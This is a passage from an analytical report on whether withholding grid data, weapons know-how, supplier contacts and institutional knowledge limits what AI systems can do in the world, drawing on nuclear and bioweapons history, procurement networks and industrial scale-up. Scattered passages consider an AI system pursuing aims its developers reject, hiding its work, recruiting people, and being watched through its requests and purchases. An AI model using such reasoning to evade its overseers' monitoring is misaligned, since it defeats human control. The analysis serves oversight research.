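| The flow divides equally, and nobody cuts demand | 0 | 100 MW |

In the last row, lines B and C would each have to carry 50 MW. This overloads line C, which disconnects. Line B is then left with 100 MW, so it disconnects too.

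Hines and colleagues compared the abstract measures with another model, not with records of real blackouts, and they acknowledge that all such models are simplified. But if they are right, an AI system that has only a map of a grid would often misjudge which parts are critical. Data on ratings, flows and electrical properties deserve more protection than the map, but they are also the data that a legitimate planning program needs most.

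### Rules on infrastructure data

American rules make a similar distinction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) restricts access to specific engineering and design details of energy infrastructure that could help someone plan an attack, but not to information that only gives a facility's general location. People with a legitimate need can apply for the details, but normally have to identify themselves and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Hines and colleagues obtained their grid data through FERC's request process and worked without the actual locations.

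Other rules protect information that companies give to the government. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 exempts qualifying voluntary submissions from public disclosure. Under a 2018 law, all but the smallest community water systems must assess their own risks but send the Environmental Protection Agency only a certificate that they have done so. The Federal Communications Commission presumes that telephone companies' outage reports are confidential.

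These rules mainly control who receives information. An AI model trained on restricted data is a harder case, because some of the data may remain in its parameters after engineers delete the files. A model that only reads the data during a task raises fewer such problems, as long as nobody keeps its notes.

### What grid operators give their AI systems

Grid operators want help with their long queue of projects to study. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* cites an estimate that more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to American grids at the end of 2025. Projects that started operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the interconnection process.

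PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States, announced a planning project with Google and Tapestry, a team at Google's parent company Alphabet (PJM, 2025). Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes a plan to combine dozens of databases and tools into a single model of PJM's network. The project's AI tools would also speed up checks that applicants for grid connections hold the necessary land rights, according to E&E News' *Google, PJM unveil AI plan to transform electric grid*. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that one of these tools, HyperQ, checks applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a job that normally takes weeks.

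The electricity company Duke Energy uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that work with its existing grid models, simulation software, scripts and engineering standards. AWS says the agents have cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. The simulation software still does the physics calculations, and engineers make the final decisions.

Both projects give the AI system institutional knowledge. PJM's tools deal with land records and applicants' paperwork as well as the grid, and Duke's agents have the company's own standards and models. The safeguards are human decisions and control over who can use the system. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke are having success with parts of the process, but the figures for time saved come from the companies involved and don't show whether the studies are as accurate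 as before.

Other projects give the AI system mostly physical data. Brookhaven's GridSearch searches thousands of places where a data centre could connect for those that would cost less and cause less disruption. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that GridSearch's model learns from voltages, power and frequency instead of text. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers tools for forecasting large loads and detecting unusual market prices. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that ERCOT is now working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

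Confidentiality still discourages some uses. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) calls it one of the main barriers to language models in energy, and cites a review that found none deployed on real grid infrastructure. Duke's agents suggest that the review's finding is out of date for planning work, though not necessarily for the live operation of a grid. The paper's own system runs entirely on local computers, which keeps confidential readings from outside companies without reducing what the model knows.

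Language models also seem less suited to finding chokepoints than to related planning work. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four language-model agents used simulation software for three planning tasks and did well overall. But they had trouble deciding how to search for the "most critical lines" and missed a line failure that made a plan unworkable. They also put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first. The researchers suggest giving the agents reference documents with more specific criteria for ranking lines.

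GPT-5.4, one of the four, repeatedly requested network details missing from the summary it had received. An engineer would probably do the same, so overseers who monitor such requests should expect many of them to be innocent.

### Anonymized and synthetic networks

Removing the names from a network doesn't make the results less accurate, because the equations don't use them. The program calculates the same shortages whether the three lines are labelled A, B and C or named after the valleys they cross. However, anyone who can compare the pattern of connections with a public map may be able to identify the network. Denying the program access to such maps would prevent it from making that comparison.

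Developers can also alter the numbers, but this damages the results. Suppose they change each capacity by up to 10%, so that lines A, B and C appear as 55, 45 and 44 MW. The program would then calculate shortages of 11, 1 and 0 MW. Lines A and B are equally important but now look very different, and the engineers might pay to protect against the loss of only one. In a reliability check, alterations large enough to hide the chokepoints from an AI system also hide them from the engineers who asked for them.

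The third option is to train on synthetic networks that resemble real ones and add real data later. Puech and colleagues did this with GENCO, a program that learns to approximate the three main grid calculations. Operational data are usually too sensitive to publish, so they released 4 million synthetic cases based on eight network layouts. They then used a limited amount of real data to adapt GENCO to the network of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, which has about 1,200 nodes. According to Brookhaven, the utility's data stayed under strict security controls.

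GENCO calculated power flows up to 30 times as fast as a standard method. But it's difficult to say how much accuracy is lost by training on synthetic data. Puech and colleagues note that there is no established measure of how closely synthetic operating conditions match real ones, or of how well performance on synthetic grids carries over to real ones. Brookhaven National Laboratory reports that after pretraining on 100 smaller grids, GENCO needed half as much data to adapt to a new one, but that good performance on a completely unfamiliar grid remains an open problem. The laboratory recommends using GENCO to screen large numbers of cases and a conventional program to recalculate any that look suspicious or critical.

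Synthetic training therefore reduces developers' need for real data, but the final calculation still requires accurate data about the real grid. A utility could train a system on synthetic networks, run it on an accurate grid model with the names removed, and then reset it to its earlier state. Engineers working outside the system would match the labelled lines to real ones. This would work for deciding that line C needs another 10 MW of capacity. Choosing a route for a new line is harder to separate from local knowledge, because somebody has to know who owns the land.

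## Know-how and organization in weapons programmes

A government that receives a design for a new weapon may have much less of what it needs to build it than an electricity company that receives a plan for a stronger power line, which already has the crews, money and legal right to proceed. Several weapons programmes failed despite having good scientific information. Their history is some of the best evidence on what else is needed to carry out a design, although only one of the projects resembled an experiment.

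### A design from public sources

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design one without any secret information. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time, and American officials worried about who would be next. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

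The physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. They could read anything public and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, in case a member gave something away with a raised eyebrow. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could also describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. The weapon had to be powerful enough that having a few would give a small country significant influence in its foreign relations.

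The laboratory had planned for one year, but the project took three, with the physicists working part time. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. After Dobson and Selden gave their last briefing, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

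Public information was therefore enough for a credible design, at least for these three. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the designers of the first one. The records mention possible security leaks at the laboratory and in published work, but the Department of Energy has removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

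The anonymous calculations may have helped the physicists a good deal by letting them check uncertain choices one at a time. A small country working alone would have had no experienced designers to ask.

The experiment also left out nearly everything that comes after the design. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had factories able to make five to ten weapons a year. A typical estimate for a plant to produce the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in the weapon) was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design had taken about three person-years. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't establish it, because nobody had to obtain the material, build the plant or manage the staff.

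Even on paper, the physicists needed some institutional facts. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" ruled that the country could afford only one kind of fissile material. The physicists then chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was a more appealing problem, though they admitted that the other would have been ready much sooner. A critique by F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain pointed out that a real government might have cared more about quick results. The design was technically sound but might not have suited the government it was meant for, and one would expect the same mistake from an AI system that knows physics but little about governments.

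In other ways the team resembled a domain-restricted system, since it received technical literature, produced a document and communicated with its overseers through one narrow channel. But Dobson and his colleagues had lived among institutions all their lives, so the project didn't test whether someone without that background could have done the same.

### Skill that no document contains

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and pass on in person. Their definition of explicit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is whatever people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and send to strangers. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons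 would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work, even if it still had the documents.

Physicists first expected the bomb to be easy to design and thought the difficulty lay in producing enough fissile material. In a newspaper summary of the argument for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

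*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a paper by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives much of the further evidence from later programmes. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two weapons tests failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The Soviet Union had plans from a spy at Los Alamos but still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also had trouble copying the bomb, although it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with that level of judgement.

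None of these cases isolates the effect of tacit skill. Livermore's designers were trying new materials and methods, which might have failed even with experienced designers. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in its four years, so much of the delay may have had nothing to do with design. Pakistan looks like a better test, although the account rests on news reports. It reportedly received a design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and this seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

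Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't necessarily stop. He calls the missing skill a "show slower" instead of a show stopper. This fits the earlier arithmetic about guessing, in which a planner that can survive failures eventually gets the facts right. Livermore could survive two failed tests because the American government backed it. A group with one batch of material and no legal protection could not have continued so easily.

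It also helps explain why the Nth Country physicists succeeded. Nobody built their device, so they never faced the mistakes that appear only in a workshop or on a test site. The people who judged the design and calculated the test results presumably drew on two decades of American experience, and so supplied some of the tacit knowledge the physicists lacked.

Equipment can sometimes replace tacit knowledge. When biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. A language model can't learn from text what nobody has written down, so a developer who counts on missing skill to contain an AI system gets this protection without filtering anything. But the protection weakens as manufacturers build the skill into equipment, and an implementer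 with experienced staff can supply the missing skill immediately. Researchers have begun to study how well AI advice makes up for missing experience in a laboratory trial with novices.

### Five biological weapons programmes

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that having the right information and experts doesn't guarantee success in making biological weapons, because success also depends on how a programme organizes and manages its work. She therefore rejects the expectation that small groups would have made these weapons easily because they need no rare material comparable to enriched uranium. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same title, which Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) summarize and criticize in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, with a reply from her.

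Her book compares the large American and Soviet programmes with the smaller covert ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She divides the influences on each programme into internal ones, such as management style and the organization of work, and external ones, such as foreign help, money and political priority. She considers documents an incomplete record of knowledge, because scientists routinely modify a written procedure to make it work and rarely record the changes. A new laboratory therefore usually needs a visit from someone who has done the procedure before. A similar problem arose in nuclear weapons work in the early 2000s, when the American government struggled to reproduce a foam for its Trident missile warheads after many of the specialists had retired.

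The American programme lasted almost three decades and had complete facilities for research, production and testing, but it produced nothing that suited the armed forces. Ouagrham-Gormley blames poor coordination, repeated reorganizations and low priority. The programme had nobody to keep political leaders informed and maintain funding, as General Leslie Groves had done for the wartime atomic bomb project, so work stopped and started.

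The Soviet programme had a 20-year head start and far more resources, but by the 1960s its achievements were similar to those of the American programme. Central planners were rigid, the security police and the Communist Party interfered, and some staff faked results. Facilities were far apart and kept secrets from one another, so when one director found a better way of working, it didn't spread. In its last two decades the programme expanded enormously but failed to reach its main new scientific goal.

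The smaller programmes did worse. Iraq started with reasonably good scientists but replaced many of them with party loyalists, who worked in fear. South Africa's authorities, by contrast, left their programme alone, and its director used its resources for personal gain. Aum Shinrikyo had money and a stable base, but it lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

Secrecy made these problems worse. A covert programme tends to choose people for their loyalty and keep its teams apart, and its scientists can't consult outsiders when they get stuck. After the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons, the Soviet programme had to work this way on a huge scale, which was very expensive and badly damaged the quality of its science. This finding probably applies to AI systems better than most, because a system whose aims its developers would reject would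 also have to hide its work and would have few people to ask for help.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, objects that the book doesn't say clearly enough what counts as success. An accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. A programme can therefore fail by military standards and still be capable of causing mass death. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a footnote in the book defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that an accident is not a weapon. Her definition is reasonable for assessing weapons programmes, but Hymans's point seems more important for assessing AI systems, because good organization may be much less necessary for a disaster than for a reliable result.

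Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organization was as bad as she describes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists hide from Moscow, which Iraqi scientists could not do under Saddam Hussein. She answers that Soviet scientists were far from independent, and that South Africa shows that independence may achieve little. But she also credits some facility directors and political figures with overcoming the system's faults, which is fairly close to Hymans's suggestion.

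Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thinks the Soviet programme had too many faults to be a good test of what newer biological methods could do in a better-run programme. He also wanted a table comparing all five cases. Ouagrham-Gormley worried that a table would oversimplify how the influences interact. That concern is fair, but without a table readers can't easily check which influences mattered most.

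### Centrifuges built without much help

Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, give a less reassuring picture. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. He told MIT News (*3 Questions*) that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his view that 14 of them needed only minimal technical and human resources.

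Kemp's explanation is that the necessary engineering tools were very advanced in the 1950s and have since become ordinary. Through the same process, machines took over the work of the technician with golden hands. He also cites formerly secret studies by the American and British governments that reached similar conclusions. These studies are useful support because both governments had an interest in believing that export controls worked.

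His evidence conflicts less with Ouagrham-Gormley's than it first appears. He agrees that one difficulty remains for a state, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own political and bureaucratic institutions held them back. Dennis describes the same weakness in Libya. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, whose purchasing network supplied several countries, apparently promised Libya a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but it was unclear who in Libya could have used it.

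A centrifuge is also a much narrower goal than a weapon. Most of the countries that built centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never made a bomb. Kemp thinks they mostly chose to stop because they valued good relations with other countries more. If so, their history shows that modest teams can master one difficult component, but not whether those teams could have built the rest of a weapon.

### Sorting the obstacles

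Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. To judge the enabling claim, it helps to separate written knowledge from skill, and the ability to organize people from the authority to command them. The entries below are rough judgements based on the accounts above.

| Case | Explicit technical knowledge | Tacit skill | Organizational ability | Materials | Political authority |
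|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country design | Public sources were enough | Experts probably supplied some | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| First American atomic bomb | Much still to discover | Developed on the job | Strong | Very scarce | Slow to come, then strong |
| Livermore's first tests | Complete access | Lacking | Little evidence either way | Available | Strong |
| American biological weapons | Good | Good in places | Poor coordination | Available | Low priority |
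| Soviet biological weapons | Good | Scattered between sites | Poor | Plentiful, with some shortages | Strong but disruptive |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Fair at first | Lost with the scientists | Poor | Little evidence either way | Strong but violent |
| South African biological weapons | Limited | Limited | Poor | Diverted by the director | Left the programme alone |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Limited | Lost in a move | Poor | Ample money | None outside the cult |
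| Independent centrifuge programmes | Within reach | Within reach | Adequate | Within reach | Usually stopped short of weapons |
| Libyan nuclear programme | Partly for sale | Lacking | Poor | Partly for sale | Strong |

Lack of explicit knowledge was rarely the main obstacle, which weakens the case for policies that rely on keeping technical documents secret. Every programme that clearly fell short of its aims was poorly organized. However, organizational ability differs from institutional knowledge, which affects how far these cases support the claim that institutional knowledge enables real-world action.

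Part of the know-how behind a weapons programme is institutional. Dennis describes how the American bomb project nearly failed to start. The armed services had little interest in a weapon, and a government committee on uranium accomplished little. Vannevar Bush, who took charge of wartime research in 1940, asked the National Academy of Sciences for three separate reports. Once the third concluded that a weapon was feasible in a reasonable time, he went back to President Roosevelt, who approved a larger effort. Bush knew whose endorsement would allow the president to approve it, which he could not have learned from a physics textbook. Groves, who later ran the project, had just built the Pentagon and knew how to assemble staff and materials across the country.

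Other parts of organizational ability are closer to tacit skill, such as getting chemists and engineers to trust one another. Still others depend on formal authority. Groves could sign contracts and hire people because the Army had appointed him, and someone with the same knowledge but no appointment could not have done so.

The failures also suggest that competence and institutional knowledge together are not sufficient. Soviet and Iraqi leaders presumably understood their institutions very well, since they had risen to the top of them. They used that understanding mainly to stay in control, and the informers and loyalists who helped them do so damaged the scientific work. Knowing how an institution responds helps someone gain power over it, but doesn't guarantee that it will then produce anything.

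No case properly tests whether knowledge of how governments and suppliers work is necessary, because every programme had people with that knowledge. The Nth Country Experiment came closest, but it produced only a report. That report would have been very useful to a government that had everything the physicists assumed, so here too the implementer would probably have supplied the missing knowledge.

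### Few cases and powerful states

There are few cases relative to the number of possible explanations. Ouagrham-Gormley names three internal and five external influences on a programme. Even if each could only be good or bad, there would be 256 combinations, and she has five cases. Iraq's programme suffered from secrecy, violence, inexperienced staff and interruptions all at once, so nobody can say how it would have done with only one of these problems.

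Secrecy affects historians as well as scientists. The public version of the Nth Country report omits its bibliography and main conclusions. Former participants in a weapons programme may exaggerate its difficulties or blame their managers for them. Eden and colleagues agree that American intelligence agencies have a poor record of judging such programmes from outside, so their estimates from the time can't fill many of the gaps.

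Selection bias is probably the most serious problem. Historians study programmes that succeeded, or that inspectors, defectors or courts exposed. A small project that failed quietly, or that succeeded at something modest and stayed hidden, may have left no trace. The sample of centrifuge programmes is larger, but it too includes only those Kemp could find.

Conclusions about states are also hard to apply to AI systems. A state can tax its citizens, draft scientists, seize land and keep an unsuccessful laboratory open for 20 years. An AI system has none of these powers unless somebody lends them to it. If governments with these powers often failed, an AI system acting alone should find a comparable project very difficult, however much it has read about institutions.

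Weapons programmes are an extreme case, though, because they combine unfamiliar technology with dangerous materials and, often, a need for secrecy. A plan to gain influence through ordinary business has none of these features. It could use willing suppliers, staff who already have the skills, and laws that protect the buyer. It would need much less tacit skill and political authority than a weapons programme would, and its success might depend much more on knowing which firms to approach and on what terms.

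## Procurement networks and industrial scale-up

Knowledge of which firms to approach is valuable enough that people have sold it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* describes a report by the IISS, a London research institute, on Khan's purchasing network. Khan gave Iran an "address book" of suppliers, along with centrifuges, designs and components.

Along with designs, his customers could buy the services of middlemen who had the standing, contacts and finance to place orders. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear threats, describes a group of middlemen from several countries around Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman. The Malaysia Police (2004) investigated allegations that Tahir had used a company to make parts for Libya's uranium enrichment programme, and CBS News' *Libya, Iran On Nuke Customer List* calls him the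 network's alleged financier.

The network's contacts helped Iran much more than Libya. As Dennis noted, Libya may have had nobody who could use what it bought, and it gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 without an operating enrichment plant. Iran later ran thousands of centrifuges. The contacts probably saved both countries years of searching, but Iran seems to have got a working plant because it had engineers and persisted. This is a rough judgement, because two customers are too few to separate the causes and Iran also had more time.

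The network also depended on trust between people who could not take each other to court. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran withheld information about its suppliers for months, then revealed that they existed in October 2003, when it had to convince international inspectors about its own activities. Much more information came out when Libya decided to give up its programmes. Each additional contact makes a secret plan more likely to be exposed. If each of 20 contacts has an independent 5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that all of them stay silent that year is about 36%. An AI system that recruited people for a plan its developers would reject would face the same problem.

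### Iraq's purchases and export controls

United Nations inspectors later reconstructed much of the Iraqi government's own buying for its weapons programmes. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, covers chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided important technology, equipment or materials for these programmes. About 80 branches of foreign banks took part in the transactions, along with brokers and dozens of shipping companies. Some suppliers knew what their goods were for, but many did not.

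At first, Iraq's procurement took little special knowledge and relied mainly on money and the legal capacity of a state. Iraqi organizations opened accounts, negotiated with suppliers and signed contracts much as any other buyer would. Foreign companies were glad to sell to a government with oil revenue and good credit. Foreign contractors also supplied know-how, designing most of the plants in the chemical programme.

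That changed after 1984, when a United Nations mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the war between Iran and Iraq. Several governments began to require export licences for certain chemicals. In 1985 some of them began coordinating their rules through an informal body, the Australia Group, and in 1987 seven states set up a similar arrangement for missile technology. By the late 1980s Iraq's chemical programme was short of supplies, its biological programme had failed to buy some of the equipment it wanted, and its missile projects had slowed.

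Iraq kept buying despite the controls by relying more on intermediaries. Costs rose because each additional intermediary needed payment, accounts and paperwork. Institutional knowledge therefore became more valuable to Iraq once governments tried to obstruct its purchases.

Money and state authority probably account for most of what Iraq obtained before 1984, and knowledge of intermediaries for a growing share afterwards. This estimate isn't very firm, because there was no similar buyer without oil money for comparison and UNMOVIC based its account on Iraq's own 2002 declaration, although inspectors had checked many of Iraq's claims against other sources.

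Unlike withholding knowledge, export controls can stop a buyer who knows exactly which firm makes a product, because the sale can still be refused a licence. Purchases also leave records that the buyer can't destroy. Inspectors found traces of Iraq's purchases in ministries, banks and suppliers' files, and on packaging labels. Information from one former supplier helped them press Iraq into disclosing part of its biological weapons programme in 1995. Developers worried about an AI system's plans could similarly monitor its purchases and contracts, which may be easier than working out what it has inferred.

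### Soviet machines in Chinese steel plants

To get a working plant, a buyer with the right equipment still needs people who can install it, adjust it to local materials, notice when the output is bad and find out why. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, and a secret buyer can't easily ask the manufacturer for help. The effect of such help is hard to measure in weapons programmes, but a lawful transfer of factories from the Soviet Union to China provides unusually good evidence of how much it matters.

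In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial projects, many of them copies of Soviet factories. Each of the 304 plants in the steel projects was supposed to receive modern machinery and about three years of training from Soviet experts. Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) used this interruption to compare plants that had received different amounts of help.

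| What the plants had received | Number of plants | Effect on steel output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machinery nor training | 115 | Baseline |
| Machinery only | 91 | 12% above the baseline after seven years, with no clear difference after 20 |
| Machinery and training | 98 | Above the machinery-only plants by 8% after two years, 19% after 20 and 49% after 40 |

The plans for three Chinese steel plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, each included a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, so that plant had to keep its old Chinese equipment. Baotou and Tangshan received their furnaces. The Soviet experts were delayed, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and reached only Baotou before they had to leave. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers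 were copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping much of their output.

Almost all of the advantage that remained after 20 years came from training, since by then the plants that had received only machinery were doing no better than those that had received neither machinery nor training. The trained plants developed new processes and replaced the Soviet machines as they became obsolete. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive, which didn't happen around the plants that had received only machinery.

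The comparison can't show whether training could have replaced the new machinery, because no group received training alone. All 304 plants belonged to a state that could assign them workers and raw materials. The whole programme, including other industries, cost the equivalent of about 46% of China's economic output in 1949. Capital and legal authority were probably essential, but they were nearly equal across the groups, so their effects don't appear in the table. Trust between the two governments mattered too, because the help ended when the alliance broke down and the experts took their documents home.

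The estimate for training is fairly reliable, at least for Chinese steel. The groups had similar output, staff and locations beforehand, and Giorcelli and Li found no sign that the government later favoured one group with more inputs or loans. Plants in a planned economy had reasons to misreport their results, but tonnes of steel were harder to fake than profits because the factories receiving the steel could check deliveries.

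It is less clear how much of the training counts as institutional knowledge. Engineers studied mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as planning methods, and supervisors learned about quality control and managing workers. The study can't separate the technical lessons from the organizational ones, and neither had much to do with markets or law. A developer could withhold every fact about banks and governments from an AI system and still leave in most of what the Soviet experts taught.

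### What Calship's workers learned

Factories can also learn by producing. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. This relationship is called the learning curve. In terms of labour, it is

hours for unit n = hours for unit 1 × n^(−b)

where b measures how fast hours fall. Each doubling multiplies them by 2^(−b).

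The American Liberty ships of the Second World War are a famous example. ATD (2005), an association for workplace trainers, reports that 16 shipyards delivered 2,580 of these cargo ships in four years. At the Calship yard in California, the first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the fastest, three years later, took 406,000. Calship built 336 Liberty ships. If the fastest was also the last, b is about 0.25, and each doubling reduced the hours by about 16%:

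| Ship | Hours on the curve |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1,730,000 |
| 2nd | 1,460,000 |
| 4th | 1,220,000 |
| 16th | 870,000 |
| 64th | 610,000 |
| 256th | 430,000 |
| 336th | 406,000 |

The result doesn't depend much on when the yard built its fastest ship. If that ship were the 150th, the reduction per doubling would be 18%. However, comparing the first ship with the fastest one, instead of a typical late one, somewhat overstates the improvement.

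A curve like this doesn't show that experience caused the improvement. Lower costs can increase demand, and therefore production, so the causation may run the other way. Better machines and methods developed elsewhere may also lower costs over the same period. When production grows at a steady percentage rate, the logarithm of total output rises nearly in a straight line over time, so statistical methods can't easily separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

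Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, got around this by studying American military production during the Second World War. Military needs largely determined demand, and output rose sharply and then fell. For example, Ford's production of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped steeply by the following spring, but the hours per car kept falling. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity, cost data on more than 500 products and contract price indices, they attributed about half of the average cost reduction to experience and half to improvements that came with time.

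If that split applied to Calship, experience would have saved about 8% per doubling and brought the hours down to roughly 840,000, with improvements from other sources accounting for the rest. But the split is an average, and products differed widely. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's study of the Boeing factory that made B-17 bombers, *Learning by New Experiences*, found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed.

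Calship may have learned less than its learning curve suggests. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of learning changed considerably once he included new data on investment in the yards. Part of the improvement also came from building lower-quality ships. His 1997 draft measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

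Perhaps a quarter to a half of Calship's improvement came from knowledge gained at work. The upper figure rests on the assumption that the yard resembled the average military product, and the lower one is a guess at what remains after allowing for the extra equipment. Neither includes the value of legal authority, because every yard had a government that ordered and paid for its ships and could direct steel to it. The value of trust is just as hard to measure from these figures. But earlier research found that the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management mattered.

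Pressure can also make factories look for better methods. Ilzetzki found that productivity in wartime aircraft plants rose most where capacity was tightest, as plants changed their production methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. But according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, despite gains in single products, total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, as factories switched suddenly to unfamiliar products and dealt with shortages.

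Learning curves complicate the use of prices in a restricted design system. An optimizer that received only the labour needed for Calship's hundredth ship, about 550,000 hours, would underestimate the average labour per ship for a run of four new ships by more than 60%. A better estimate would require the size of the production run and the workers' learning rate. Developers could supply both as numbers without revealing anything about the yard.

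### Vaccine production in 2020 and 2021

Designing a product can take far less time than producing it at scale. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, finalized the genetic sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists shared the virus's genome. Trials took most of the year. In December, regulators authorized two mRNA vaccines, but most of the world's population did not get a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine until well into 2021 or later.

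Shortages were one reason. Pfizer, whose vaccine used similar technology, halved its production target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials took longer to arrive than it had expected. In 2021 manufacturers competed for special fats, filters and the disposable bags that line production tanks. A simple model of such a bottleneck, with invented figures, is

doses per month = the smallest of (fats, filters, vials), each measured in doses

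If a manufacturer has enough fats for 40 million doses, filters for 25 million and vials for 60 million, it can make 25 million doses. More fats or vials would not increase output. Adding a filter supplier with capacity for 10 million doses would raise output to 35 million, so that supplier's name would be extremely valuable to know. Adding two such suppliers would raise output only to 40 million, because the fats would then run out.

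Knowing a supplier's name doesn't help a buyer if the supplier has to serve someone else first. The American government used the Defense Production Act to give its own COVID-19 vaccine contracts priority with suppliers. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to lift restrictions on exports of raw materials. He knew which materials he needed and where they came from, but lacked the authority to get them. India also restricted exports of finished vaccines that spring.

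Permission to copy a vaccine wasn't enough to produce it at scale. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. Afrigen, a South African company, made its own version of the vaccine from public information, but only at laboratory scale and not until early 2022. Moderna expanded production much faster by transferring its process to Lonza, an established Swiss manufacturer, under a contract that gave both companies reasons to share what they knew.

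A factory can have the design, money and government contracts it needs and still fail because of poor organization and quality control. Emergent BioSolutions had all three when workers at its Baltimore factory mixed up ingredients from two vaccines in early 2021 and spoiled enough of Johnson & Johnson's for up to 15 million doses. Regulators lost confidence in the factory and halted production there for months.

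Manufacturing know-how and knowledge of suppliers probably mattered a great deal in the scale-up, but mostly to companies that already had factories, advance orders and regulators' trust. As a rough guess, knowledge explains much of the difference between Lonza and Afrigen, while legal priority explains more of the difference between American and Indian access to materials. No percentage would be reliable, because the companies also differed in money, equipment and experience, and nobody varied these separately.

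## Field trials and incidents with AI agents

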